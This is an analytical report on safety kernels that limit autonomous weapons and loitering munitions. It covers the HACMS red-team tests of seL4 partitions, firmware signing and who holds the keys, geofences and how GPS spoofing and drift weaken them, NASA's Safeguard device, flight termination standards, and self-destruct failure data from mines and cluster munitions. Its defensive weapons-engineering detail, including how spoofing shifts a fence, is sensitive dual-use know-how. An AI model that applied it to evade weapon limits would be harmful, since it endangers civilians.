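The strongest public evidence that partitions can hold against skilled attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) describes the work on two aircraft, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Both had a flight control computer and a separate mission computer, which handled the radio link and the camera.

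A red team of professional attackers first tried to break into the original software. They got into the quadcopter easily and into the helicopter within an hour. They then reached the helicopter's flight controls from its mission computer, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

The engineers then put seL4 on the mission computers. On the helicopter, they first ran the old mission software and its Linux operating system in a virtual machine. In later phases, they divided the software into components and rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. On the quadcopter, the camera software remained an untrusted program in its own virtual machine.

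DARPA gave the red team six weeks to attack the modified helicopter from outside, and they failed. It then let them start from inside the camera's partition, but they still couldn't reach other systems or disrupt anything beyond the camera. The engineers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, and the attackers again could not get out of the partition. The red team had the design documents and source code throughout, so the result did not depend on keeping the design secret.

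Cofer and colleagues describe one flight attack that closely resembles a faulty weapon update. The attack used malicious code in the camera software to try to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace, but the final version of the system blocked it. Another attack used a device plugged into a USB socket to try to spread a virus from the data logger to the rest of the mission software, and it also failed.

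The mathematical proofs covered only part of each aircraft's software:

- For seL4, machine-checked proofs show that the executable program matches its specification and enforces the isolation its designers configured.
- For the system design, automated tools checked properties such as whether the helicopter would act on messages from a ground station without the necessary authority.
- For the code in Ivory, the language guarantees memory safety, which does not by itself show that a program does the right thing.
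- The commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer had no such proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.
- The team also left most of the tool that assembled the final software unverified, although they did verify the code that passes messages between seL4 partitions.

The red team found no exploitable weakness in the re-engineered parts, so HACMS is good evidence for isolation. But an autonomous weapon needs more than isolation. The attackers had to break out of the camera's partition to change the helicopter's route, whereas a weapon's targeting software already has permission to steer, so it can send a disastrous command without breaking out of its partition.

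HACMS also assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. An envelope exists to impose such limits, so a weapon needs a monitor as well as partitions. Combining the two still requires care. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

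The method has become easier to apply to older software. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports moving existing flight code into virtual machines on seL4 without changing the source code. This approach would suit a weapons developer who wants to keep familiar tools, but it protects the monitor only if the monitor has its own partition. A virtual machine does not separate the programs inside it from one another.

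### Signed firmware and who holds the keys

Partitions protect the kernel while the weapon is running, and signed firmware and secure boot protect it from being replaced while the weapon is switched off. The manufacturer digitally signs each approved version with a secret private key. A small startup program, the bootloader, holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone alters the firmware, the signature no longer matches.

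On a board with this feature enabled, PX4 starts only correctly signed firmware and otherwise stays in the bootloader. PHYTEC's *Secure Boot*, a guide for makers of embedded computers, describes a further protection on some hardware, where the keys are written in irreversibly so that nobody can later replace them.

Whoever holds the private key can change the limits. PX4 intends the feature for manufacturers, and warns that a manufacturer that loses the key can no longer sign updates and will need a debug probe, a tool that connects directly to the chip, to recover the device. Someone else with a probe might use it to install a different bootloader, unless the manufacturer has locked that connection. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* tells users to generate their own keys, but its bootloader may accept others too. In the forum thread *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure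 firmware*, a user cites documentation that three of the project's own public keys are included by default. A weapons manufacturer would want to remove any key whose owner it does not control.

A frequently updated weapon should have separate signing keys for the kernel and the mission software. The developers can hold the mission software's key and use it every week, while a separate body, such as a military test authority, can hold the kernel's key and use it rarely. If one key signs both, a developer in a hurry can change the targeting program and the limits in the same release, and the weapon will accept it.

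A signature on the firmware may also leave the settings unprotected. A developer's request on the ArduPilot forum, *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*, describes Indian certification rules that call for separate checks on the code and on critical parameters. Without the parameter check, a drone with genuine firmware could start normally even if someone had widened its geofence. The kernel therefore also needs to authenticate each mission's settings.

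Secure boot verifies who approved the software but does not check its quality, so it will start a signed version that has a serious bug. It may also start an old signed version with well-known flaws, unless the hardware records the oldest version it may accept.

### How combat aircraft separate mission software from flight control

The US Air Force is building a similar division into its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It contracted for the mission software separately, an approach it calls "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Six vendors have software contracts, and the service plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027 (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA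 Production Contracts*).

The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which performs basic flying and keeps the aircraft safe. A software company supplies the mission autonomy, which makes tactical decisions. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* called the mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The two types of autonomy connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The Air Force published it in July 2026, along with a related standard for mission systems such as sensors. In slides from *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the Department of the Air Force promised that the mission-systems standard would provide "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components.

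Test flights have shown that the software can be exchanged. On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype flew to a test area, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software, repeated the tasks and landed. General Atomics' prototype had flown earlier that month with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* also lists a Northrop Grumman aircraft that switched in flight from Hivemind back to Northrop's own software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November, Hivemind was flying several CCAs in formation and carrying out long-range air combat tactics.

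The Air Force says that developers can move autonomy software between aircraft in hours rather than months, but the first integration takes longer. Anduril and Shield AI worked together for several months before the YFQ-44A flew with Hivemind, and an Anduril executive called such work a "significant technical endeavor" (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs*, 2026). Later updates should be quicker. Writing for Shield AI in *Beyond the Airframe* (2026), Bradley says an upgrade takes weeks.

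These flights are good evidence that two companies' programs can use the same interface, but weaker evidence of isolation, because the mission software behaved properly. The published accounts describe no test like the one in HACMS, in which attackers took over a partition and tried to break out of it.

The division also has a narrower purpose than a safety kernel. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* states that the division allows rapid updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness, but an airworthy aircraft can still attack the wrong target. Neither that announcement nor the 2025 slides specifies which side of the interface controls weapon release. If the mission software can release a missile without a check on the other side, the division protects the aircraft but does not meet the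 no-bypass condition for its weapons.

Shield AI's monitor has the same focus on flight safety. The company planned to offer it from mid-2026 as part of the Hivemind development kit. That would make it easy to adopt, but an update to the mission software may also change a monitor that comes in the same package. To prevent this, customers would need to install and approve the monitor separately.

### Failures that cross the partition

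A monitor on its own processor will still accept a false position if it uses the same satellite receiver as the mission software. A second satellite receiver may not help, because one false signal can affect both. The monitor needs a source that fails differently, such as an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's own motion. However, an inertial sensor's position estimate drifts over time.

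If the mission computer and the kernel share a power supply, a new recognition model may make the computer draw enough extra current to lower the voltage and restart the kernel. If the restart takes half a second, a drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 20 metres with no monitor. A separate voltage regulator and a small backup battery reduce this risk. The arming circuit should also require a continuous signal from the kernel, so that the warhead cannot arm during a restart. The motors have no equally simple safe default, because cutting their power makes the drone fall.

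Partitions do not stop wrong data from passing through a permitted interface. The Little Bird helicopter's camera can lock onto a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that place. One of the engineers told Aviation Today (2017) that the camera is guiding the aircraft in this mode. False coordinates in a correctly formatted message would move the circle without breaching any partition. Similarly, if a kernel permits attacks only on tanks but relies on the mission software to identify them, it will approve an attack on a bus that the software has labelled a tank.

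A verified kernel may still need a patch. Verification shows that the kernel meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong, and an enemy may find a kind of interference that the designers never considered. If the kernel is in permanent memory, fixing it means replacing a chip in every weapon. If it can be updated, the same route can be used to remove the limits. A reasonable compromise is to require a physical connection, the separately held key and a repeat of the affected verification for any update. This is slow, and during a war there will be pressure to skip it. Until every weapon is updated, some in a stockpile will have the repaired kernel and others the defective one, so crews will need a reliable way to tell them apart before launch.

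## Geofences and flight termination systems

A geofence is one of the easier limits for a safety kernel to enforce, because the check needs only a stored map and the vehicle's position. Rocket ranges have enforced a similar limit for decades with flight termination systems, which break up a vehicle or shut down its engines if it heads somewhere dangerous. Both methods depend on knowing where the vehicle is, which is much harder in a war because opponents jam and falsify satellite navigation.

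### How a geofence works

A geofence is a polygon on a map, usually with a minimum and a maximum altitude. A stay-in region encloses the area where the vehicle may operate, and stay-out regions within it can protect places such as hospitals. The edges of each polygon must form a closed loop without crossing, or it is unclear which points are inside.

Ray casting is a common way to test whether the vehicle is inside the polygon. The software draws a straight line outward from the vehicle's position and counts the edges it crosses. The vehicle is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Lines that pass exactly through a corner need special handling, because simple code may count the corner twice or miss it. An alternative is the winding number, which is the net number of turns an observer at the vehicle's position would make while following a person who walks once around the boundary.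 The observer would make one full turn if the vehicle is inside the polygon and no net turn if it is outside.

The buffer inside the fence must cover the turning distance, about 183 m for the earlier drone at 40 m/s. De Niza and colleagues also add the distance the drone can travel between checks to the buffer for their indoor fence. A drone flying at 40 m/s and checked ten times a second would need only 4 m more.

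A weapon also needs a margin for its warhead, since a munition that explodes 20 m inside a fence can throw fragments across it. If a drone drops bombs, the kernel should check the predicted point of impact as well as the drone's own position, because a bomb released at 40 m/s from a height of 100 m lands about 180 m further on, ignoring air resistance.

### NASA's Safeguard

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a separate geofencing device for small and midsize civilian drones. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* why the team did not rely on the geofence built into a typical autopilot. That fence usually shares the autopilot's processor, operating system and sensors, so one fault can disable both. Most commercial autopilots do not meet aviation safety standards, and most geofences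 depend on satellite navigation alone. In August 2010 even a military aircraft, the US Navy's uncrewed MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

Safeguard has its own processor, power supply and positioning unit, which combines a GPS receiver, inertial sensors and an altimeter. It needs no data from the rest of the drone during flight. One output line warns the autopilot, which can then turn the drone away. A second line goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting a battery cable. Dill, Young and Hayhurst explain in *SAFEGUARD* that both lines start in a "violation" state and change only when the device has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits. This useful precaution prevents the drone from taking off before then.

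The device places two further boundaries inside the fence. The inner one triggers the warning and the outer one ends the flight. The distance from the outer one to the fence, written *ε*, is the furthest the drone could travel after termination begins. The warning comes at a distance *ρε*, where the operator chooses a value of *ρ* greater than 1. For a multirotor that loses power at height *h* and speed *v*, a rough estimate that ignores air resistance is:

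> *ε* = *v*√(2*h*/*g*)

Based on height and speed alone, a drone falling from 30 m would travel about 5 m horizontally if it had been flying at 2 m/s, and about 20 m if it had been flying at 8 m/s. Safeguard's calculation also uses the drone's mass, lift and drag, and the team was still working out how to allow for wind.

Cutting the motor is not enough for many fixed-wing drones. One that glides 10 m forward for every metre it descends could travel a kilometre from a height of 100 m. Dill and colleagues suggest forcing the ailerons and rudder of these aircraft to extreme positions to bring them down quickly. The device must be able to move those surfaces without the autopilot's wiring or power. A winged loitering munition would need the same arrangement, plus a connection that blocks the warhead.

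Dill and colleagues report that they used machine-checked proofs on the software that detects boundary violations. They wrote formal specifications for its main functions and proved many of the core sub-functions correct, including one that decides whether a ray crosses a given edge. They did not prove the whole ray-casting method correct, which they describe as quite difficult.

The proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. The team therefore compared the code with the specifications on 500 polygons, using 200 test points for each. When the two disagreed about whether a point was inside, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. This is strong evidence for the geometry code, since a rounding error at the edge matters little when the buffer is many metres wide. But this evidence does not cover the whole device. The prototype used off-the-shelf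 hardware, some of it with no reliability estimates.

In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues report a series of flight tests in which a drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle on the Langley campus with Safeguard connected to nothing else. The device gave no false alarms and missed no violations. In another series, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 m/s towards a forbidden road junction, backed away after the warning, and repeated this twice. The engineers then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning, and Safeguard's second output made the drone land before it reached the forbidden zone. NASA also describes a test in which the drone stopped operating immediately and fell into a safety net.

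These tests show that an independent device can contain a drone whose autopilot has failed. They are weaker evidence that its navigation would work in war. The engineers degraded GPS by flying near buildings rather than by jamming or spoofing it, and the flights they reported in detail used a multirotor.

### How jamming and spoofing corrupt a fence

A jammer overpowers the weak signals from navigation satellites. The receiver usually detects that it has lost its position, so the kernel can respond. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that cause the receiver to calculate a false position, which may look normal.

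Let *P* be the permitted area, *x* the vehicle's true position and *e* the error in the reported position. The monitor tests whether *x* + *e* is in *P*, which is the same as testing whether *x* is in *P* moved by −*e*. Spoofing therefore moves the whole fence in the direction opposite to the error.

Suppose a spoofer makes a munition's receiver report a position 2 km west of the true one. The kernel will then enforce a fence 2 km too far east, and the munition can fly almost 2 km beyond its eastern boundary without an alarm. A stay-out zone around a hospital shifts by the same amount, so if it extends only 500 m from the hospital, it no longer covers any of the building. The proof that the containment test is correct still holds, but the test received a false position.

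Spoofing can also make a munition inside its fence appear to be outside, which triggers the fallback and saves the target. Opponents therefore have a reason to spoof fenced weapons.

### Inertial and visual navigation

Inertial navigation needs no outside signals, but it drifts because it adds up small measurement errors along with the vehicle's real motion. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, or 18 m after one minute and about 310 m after 250 seconds. Dill and colleagues note that inertial sensors can cover short GPS outages, but that a combined system still needs GPS for long-term stability.

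An inertial estimate can expose a spoofer that suddenly moves the reported position by 2 km. A gradual shift is harder to detect. If the inertial estimate may be wrong by 100 m, the kernel must tolerate a 100 m disagreement with the satellite receiver, or ordinary drift will cause false alarms. The satellite position could then be wrong by 200 m without an alarm, if the inertial estimate is off by 100 m and the satellite position is another 100 m off in the same direction.

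The error can grow further if the kernel regularly corrects its inertial estimate from the satellite receiver, as navigation systems commonly do. A spoofer who shifts the signal gradually can then pull both estimates away from the true position together. A kernel designed for war should keep a second inertial estimate that it never corrects with satellite data after launch.

Visual odometry, one method of navigating by camera, tracks how features on the ground move between images and calculates the distance travelled. Its estimate also drifts, and it works poorly over water, fresh snow or fog. Another method compares the camera's view with stored satellite images. A correct match gives an absolute position and removes the accumulated drift. But shelling, smoke and changing seasons change how the ground looks, and a wrong match can place the vehicle's estimated position in a different village.

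In 2016, Dill and colleagues judged that no vision, laser or magnetic alternative to GPS had yet shown the reliability that Safeguard needed. Their own tests used a network of ground transmitters, which a weapon over enemy territory will not have. Camera navigation has improved since then, but a safety kernel needs a dependable limit on navigation error, which good average accuracy does not provide.

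### How drift shrinks the permitted area

Suppose a munition's position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown since its last reliable fix. After 10 km, the estimate may be 100 m wrong. The monitor has to add this to the 183 m allowed for turning, so the buffer grows to 283 m.

The table applies this to a square one kilometre across, for a drone flying at 40 m/s in still air.

| Distance since last fix | Position error | Total buffer | Share of the square left |
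|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 m | 183 m | 40% |
| 10 km | 100 m | 283 m | 19% |
| 20 km | 200 m | 383 m | 5% |
| 30 km | 300 m | 483 m | 0.1% |

The drone covers 30 km in twelve and a half minutes, by which time the buffer leaves it almost nowhere to search. In a larger square, five kilometres across, the same 483 m buffer leaves 65 per cent of the area. Without satellite navigation, commanders may therefore have to choose between large fences, which protect civilians less precisely, and short missions.

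The allowance needed also depends on whether 1 per cent is the worst error or a typical one. If errors towards the boundary are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 m, they exceed a 100 m allowance about one time in six. A 300 m allowance reduces that to about one in 740, but after only 10 km it takes up as much of the square as the allowance in the last row of the table.

Because drift accumulates in flight, a fence is most reliable near the launch point, where the munition has just had an accurate fix. A stay-out zone around the troops who launched it can work well even under jamming. Drift most weakens the boundary near the target, where civilians may be at risk.

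### When a weapon no longer knows where it is

A simple containment test returns either "inside" or "outside". A weapon's kernel also needs to return "unknown" when the weapon's position is too uncertain to decide. To do this, the kernel can store the estimated position with a circle around it that is large enough to contain the true position. The circle grows as the weapon flies and shrinks when the weapon gets a reliable position fix. If the circle overlaps a boundary, the weapon could be on either side, so the result is "unknown".

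The kernel should allow an attack only if the whole circle, plus the warhead's reach, lies inside the stay-in region and outside every stay-out region. This extends Safeguard's start-up precaution to the whole flight, because the kernel must confirm that the weapon is within its limits before allowing an attack. The kernel can block the warhead as soon as the circle touches a boundary.

The rule for flying can be more lenient. Crashing a munition the moment it loses GPS would make it useless near any jammer, and the wreck might land on someone. The munition can instead continue on its inertial estimate while it searches for a landmark or leaves the jammed area. It can't do this indefinitely, because if drift continues at 1 per cent, circling at 40 m/s adds about 24 m of error every minute. The kernel should send the munition to its disposal point while the error is still small enough for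 it to land in the cleared space there.

Commanders have a serious objection to the strict rule, because if a fenced weapon cannot attack without a trustworthy position, a cheap jammer protects everything within its range. They may prefer letting the attack continue when the position is lost, but then the fence stops working wherever someone is jamming, which in a heavily jammed war could be most of the front. It is better to give the kernel a second way to navigate and accept that some missions will fail when both methods are lost.

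### Flight termination on rocket ranges

A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within seconds. Ranges therefore require many vehicles to carry a flight termination system, which can break open a solid rocket motor, shut off liquid fuel or put an aircraft into an uncontrolled fall. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common requirements for these systems at US test ranges.

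The standard requires a flight termination system that still works if any other system on the vehicle fails. It has its own power and, typically, two separate sets of equipment called strings, each with its own battery, cables and connectors and each able to end the flight. Engineers mount the strings apart, preferably in different orientations, so that a single impact or vibration is less likely to disable both. No single fault may prevent termination or cause an accidental termination that creates an unacceptable safety risk, and termination must be irreversible once it begins.

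A flight termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. By the earlier rule for testing software versions, demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 terminations without a failure. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the requirement as met if the developer follows the standard's design rules, component tests and pre-flight checks, so the figure is predicted from engineering evidence rather than measured in trials.

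Redundancy helps greatly in reaching that figure if the strings fail independently. Two strings that each work 97 per cent of the time have a combined reliability of 0.9991. But if a tenth of each string's failures also disable the other, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0009 to about 0.0037, nearly four times what the standard allows. Strings that run identical software can fail from the same fault, so the standard requires developers to rule out credible software faults that could disable both.

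### From range officers to on-board decisions

Traditionally, a range safety officer followed the rocket's track on a display and sent the termination command by radio. The Space Shuttle's solid boosters carried explosive charges that could cut open their casings on that command, and their designers also aimed for 0.999 reliability. A human decision takes time, and a rocket travelling at 2 km per second covers another 6 km during a three-second delay. The officer also needs tracking data from the vehicle and a working radio link to it.

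An autonomous flight termination system moves the decision to end a flight from the ground to a computer on the vehicle. Before launch, engineers load mission rules, such as a line the vehicle must not cross or a range of permitted speeds. The computer checks the vehicle's position and velocity against these rules and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Florida's Eastern Range under such a system.

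RCC 319 still treats human command as the default. An autonomous system may supplement it, but may replace it only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Self-piloting aircraft must normally have a dedicated radio link for termination, and if they lose the link, they must still come down within the area prepared for a crash.

The standard has especially strict requirements for position data. An autonomous system needs at least two adequate and independent tracking sources. No single fault may produce a false position that the system cannot detect, and by default no loss of tracking may last more than three seconds. If the vehicle's guidance and the termination system share an inertial unit, the system must check it against an independent source after every critical flight event. Developers must also consider subtler faults, such as an input that stops updating while the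 processor keeps reading the old data. In a geofence, that fault would make a moving drone appear to be hovering inside its boundary.

The software needs independent verification before production and again after any modification. The system must also let engineers confirm remotely, before launch, that the loaded software and mission data are the approved versions.

### What carries over to weapons

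Independence also suits weapons, for the reasons already given for separating a weapon's kernel from its mission software. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged Safeguard could weigh about 230 grams and fit in a box of roughly 2.5 by 5 by 7.5 cm. A medium-sized loitering munition could plausibly carry that, but it would take up a large share of a very small drone's payload.

The practice of loading rules as reviewed data also carries over to weapons. Each new fence that a commander enters needs its own review, because software that works correctly will still enforce a wrong boundary. Safeguard's designers used civil aviation standards that cover, among other things, the accuracy, completeness, timeliness and traceability of map data. In war, timeliness may be the hardest to maintain, since a fence based on last week's map can leave out a school that has become a shelter in the meantime.

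Conditions on a range differ from those in a war in ways that weaken the comparison:

- **The ground below.** Ranges keep people out of the places where a terminated vehicle may fall. Safeguard's designers likewise reasoned that losing a drone is acceptable over uninhabited land. A munition may have to come down in a town.
- **The value of the vehicle.** A satellite launch can justify duplicate batteries and months of testing much more easily than a cheap munition can.
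- **The radio environment.** Range engineers design for the interference they expect, but nobody on the range is trying to defeat the system. Some range systems end the flight if they stop receiving a radio signal, and an enemy jammer could use that rule to bring down every munition within reach.
- **The flight path.** A rocket follows a planned trajectory, which makes erratic flight fairly easy to define. A munition searching for targets may turn, climb and double back in normal operation.

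The approval process also doesn't scale. Range officials can review the rules for each launch, but an army may launch hundreds of munitions in a day. It would be more practical for a test authority to approve the form of the rules in advance and let the commander supply only the coordinates. The kernel could then reject any fence that exceeds the approved maximum size or overlaps a stored protected site, and a second person could check the remaining entries against a current map.

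## Time limits, self-destruct and self-deactivation

A safety kernel can enforce a time limit more dependably than a geofence, because a clock needs no signal from outside the weapon. A cheap quartz timer with an error of 50 parts per million gains or loses only 0.06 seconds over 20 minutes. Making the munition harmless after the search is harder than ending the search on time, and the history of mines and cluster munitions gives some idea of how often self-destruct and self-deactivation fail.

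### From drifting mines to cluster munitions

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on contact mines at sea, contains some of the oldest rules of this kind. Article 1 forbids:

- unanchored mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

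The time limit for a drifting mine runs from the moment human control ends, which is also a sensible starting point for a drone that has lost its radio link. The other two rules depend on an event rather than a time limit.

Under the convention, countries whose mines could not meet the rules only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

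*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW protocol usually called Amended Protocol II, includes numerical requirements for land mines. It distinguishes self-destruction, which destroys the munition, from self-neutralization, in which a mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation, in which it becomes inoperable because a component it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

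For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol allows at most 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that at most one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If exactly 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in only 1 per cent of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The drafters evidently expected the back-up to be much more reliable than the self-destruct mechanism.

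These figures are less strict than they look because they govern how the manufacturer designs and builds the mine, and don't require anyone to measure failures in the field. They also cover only "activated" mines, not those that fail before arming. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralization, with back-up self-deactivation, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no percentage or number of days.

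The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
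5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption sets no maximum failure rate. Some governments had wanted one, typically 1 per cent, and others had wanted to exempt any submunition with a self-destruct device. Evidence about the M85, an Israeli submunition, weakened the case for both proposals.

### How the M85 performed in tests and in Lebanon

The M85 is a 292-gram bomblet, and a typical artillery shell carries 49 of them. It should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning powder charge should set it off about six seconds later. Governments and manufacturers widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet of its kind, and many claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared test results with what clearance teams found after the 2006 war in Lebanon.

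| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together had at least 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets, a dud rate of nearly 11 per cent. An ordnance expert who worked in southern Iraq in 2003 recalled two to four duds per British shell, which would be 4 to 8 per cent. British commanders had assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent.

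The Lebanese sample is biased because clearance teams reported these sites after finding duds there. A site where every bomblet exploded would not have been included, so the average for all M85s fired in Lebanon may be below 11 per cent. But the bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent and bomblets failed independently, only about one 49-bomblet shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. King and colleagues also left out shells that opened too low or not at all. Including them would raise the rate at Bafliyah to 25 per cent.

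The self-destruct device made surprisingly little difference in the Norwegian tests. It can work only if the bomblet has fully armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before then. Of the 104 duds, 95 had not fully armed. The device had a chance to work on only 35 bomblets and destroyed 26 of them. Without it, there would have been 130 duds instead of 104, and the failure rate would have been 1.4 per cent instead of 1.1.

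The back-up safety device worked in 26 of 35 cases, or 74 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 86 per cent. Testing more than 9,000 bomblets produced very little evidence about the device because the test range was hard, flat gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works. Soft ground or thick vegetation would have tested the device far more often.

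In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. Both depend on the same detonator, so neither can work if it is faulty. Two flight termination strings that run identical software have the same weakness.

Some manufacturers preferred to quote a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only armed duds. That would reduce the Norwegian figure from 1.1 to about 0.1 per cent. But 19.4 per cent of unarmed M85 duds exploded when researchers put them in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *“Dangerous dud rate” is misleading*. A fuze that has stopped partway through arming can sometimes finish arming later.

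The 11 per cent figure doesn't apply to loitering munitions, because an M85 spins violently out of an artillery shell and has a mechanical fuze, whereas a drone launches more gently and can use an electronic one. The design lessons still apply. The self-destruct timer should not depend on the warhead completing its normal arming sequence, and the self-destruct device should have its own detonator. Testers also need to disable the main fuze deliberately in some trials, or they will learn very little about the back-up.

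### Why a flat battery is more dependable than an explosive charge

For a weapon to self-destruct, the timer has to run, the circuit must still have power, and the detonator and main charge must both explode. If a chain like this has six steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 94 per cent of the time. Ageing makes failure more likely. King and colleagues cite a US Army fuze specialist who describes powder delays as notoriously sensitive to ageing and the environment.

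A munition whose fuze can fire only with electrical power self-deactivates, or becomes inoperable, simply by losing that power. A broken wire or a dead timer usually makes this happen sooner, while the same fault in a self-destruct device leaves the munition live.

A flat battery prevents the warhead from firing only if electricity is the sole way to fire it. A spring-loaded striker would still work, and so would a separate anti-handling (anti-tampering) device with its own battery. Amended Protocol II prohibits self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has stopped working.

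The battery must also be non-rechargeable. Most drones use rechargeable lithium batteries, so someone who finds a wreck could restore its power. A loitering munition that relies on self-deactivation should therefore power its fuze from a small single-use battery.

Batteries also run down at unpredictable rates, depending on temperature and load. A designer who needs a more exact time can use the capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonator. A resistor across it drains the charge steadily once the supply is cut. With a 10-microfarad capacitor and a 10-megohm resistor, the voltage falls by 99 per cent in just under eight minutes. The kernel can cut the supply with a switch that stays closed only while the kernel actively holds it closed, so a kernel failure also drains the capacitor.

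Self-deactivation leaves the explosive in place. A fire may still set it off, and a clearance team cannot tell from outside whether the battery is flat. Self-destruction removes the explosive when it works, but the blast may hurt people nearby. Over empty ground, it makes sense to try self-destruction first, with self-deactivation as the back-up, as the protocol does for mines. Over a town, it may be better to rely on self-deactivation and recover the wreck later.

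### States leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty goes further than Amended Protocol II by banning all anti-personnel mines, including those with reliable self-destruct devices. Five members have left, all citing the threat from Russia. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five have left and counts 162 remaining members.

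Withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the departing state is at war (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban*, 2025). Ukraine therefore cannot complete a withdrawal while it is fighting, but it argues that it can suspend some of its obligations in the meantime. Landmine Monitor, the ban campaign's annual research report, disputes this, according to UN News (2025).

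Lithuania has also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study with a *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), partly to rebut recent claims that better self-destruct mechanisms have reduced the humanitarian problem. The organisation maintains that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. It campaigns against these weapons, so its judgement is not neutral, but anyone who disputes that judgement should be able to produce failure rates from combat.

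For a state that is outside the Mine Ban Treaty but bound by Amended Protocol II, the 30- and 120-day limits are once again the main restriction on scattered anti-personnel mines, so the reliability of self-destruct devices matters more. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

### When a loitering munition's clock should start

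A mine's timer can start when the mine lands. Because a loitering munition first flies to its search area, its designers can choose from several points at which to start the timer.

| Clock starts at | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Needs no position fix or radio link | Wind changes how much time is left for searching |
| Entry into the search area | Fixes the length of the search | A false position can start it late |
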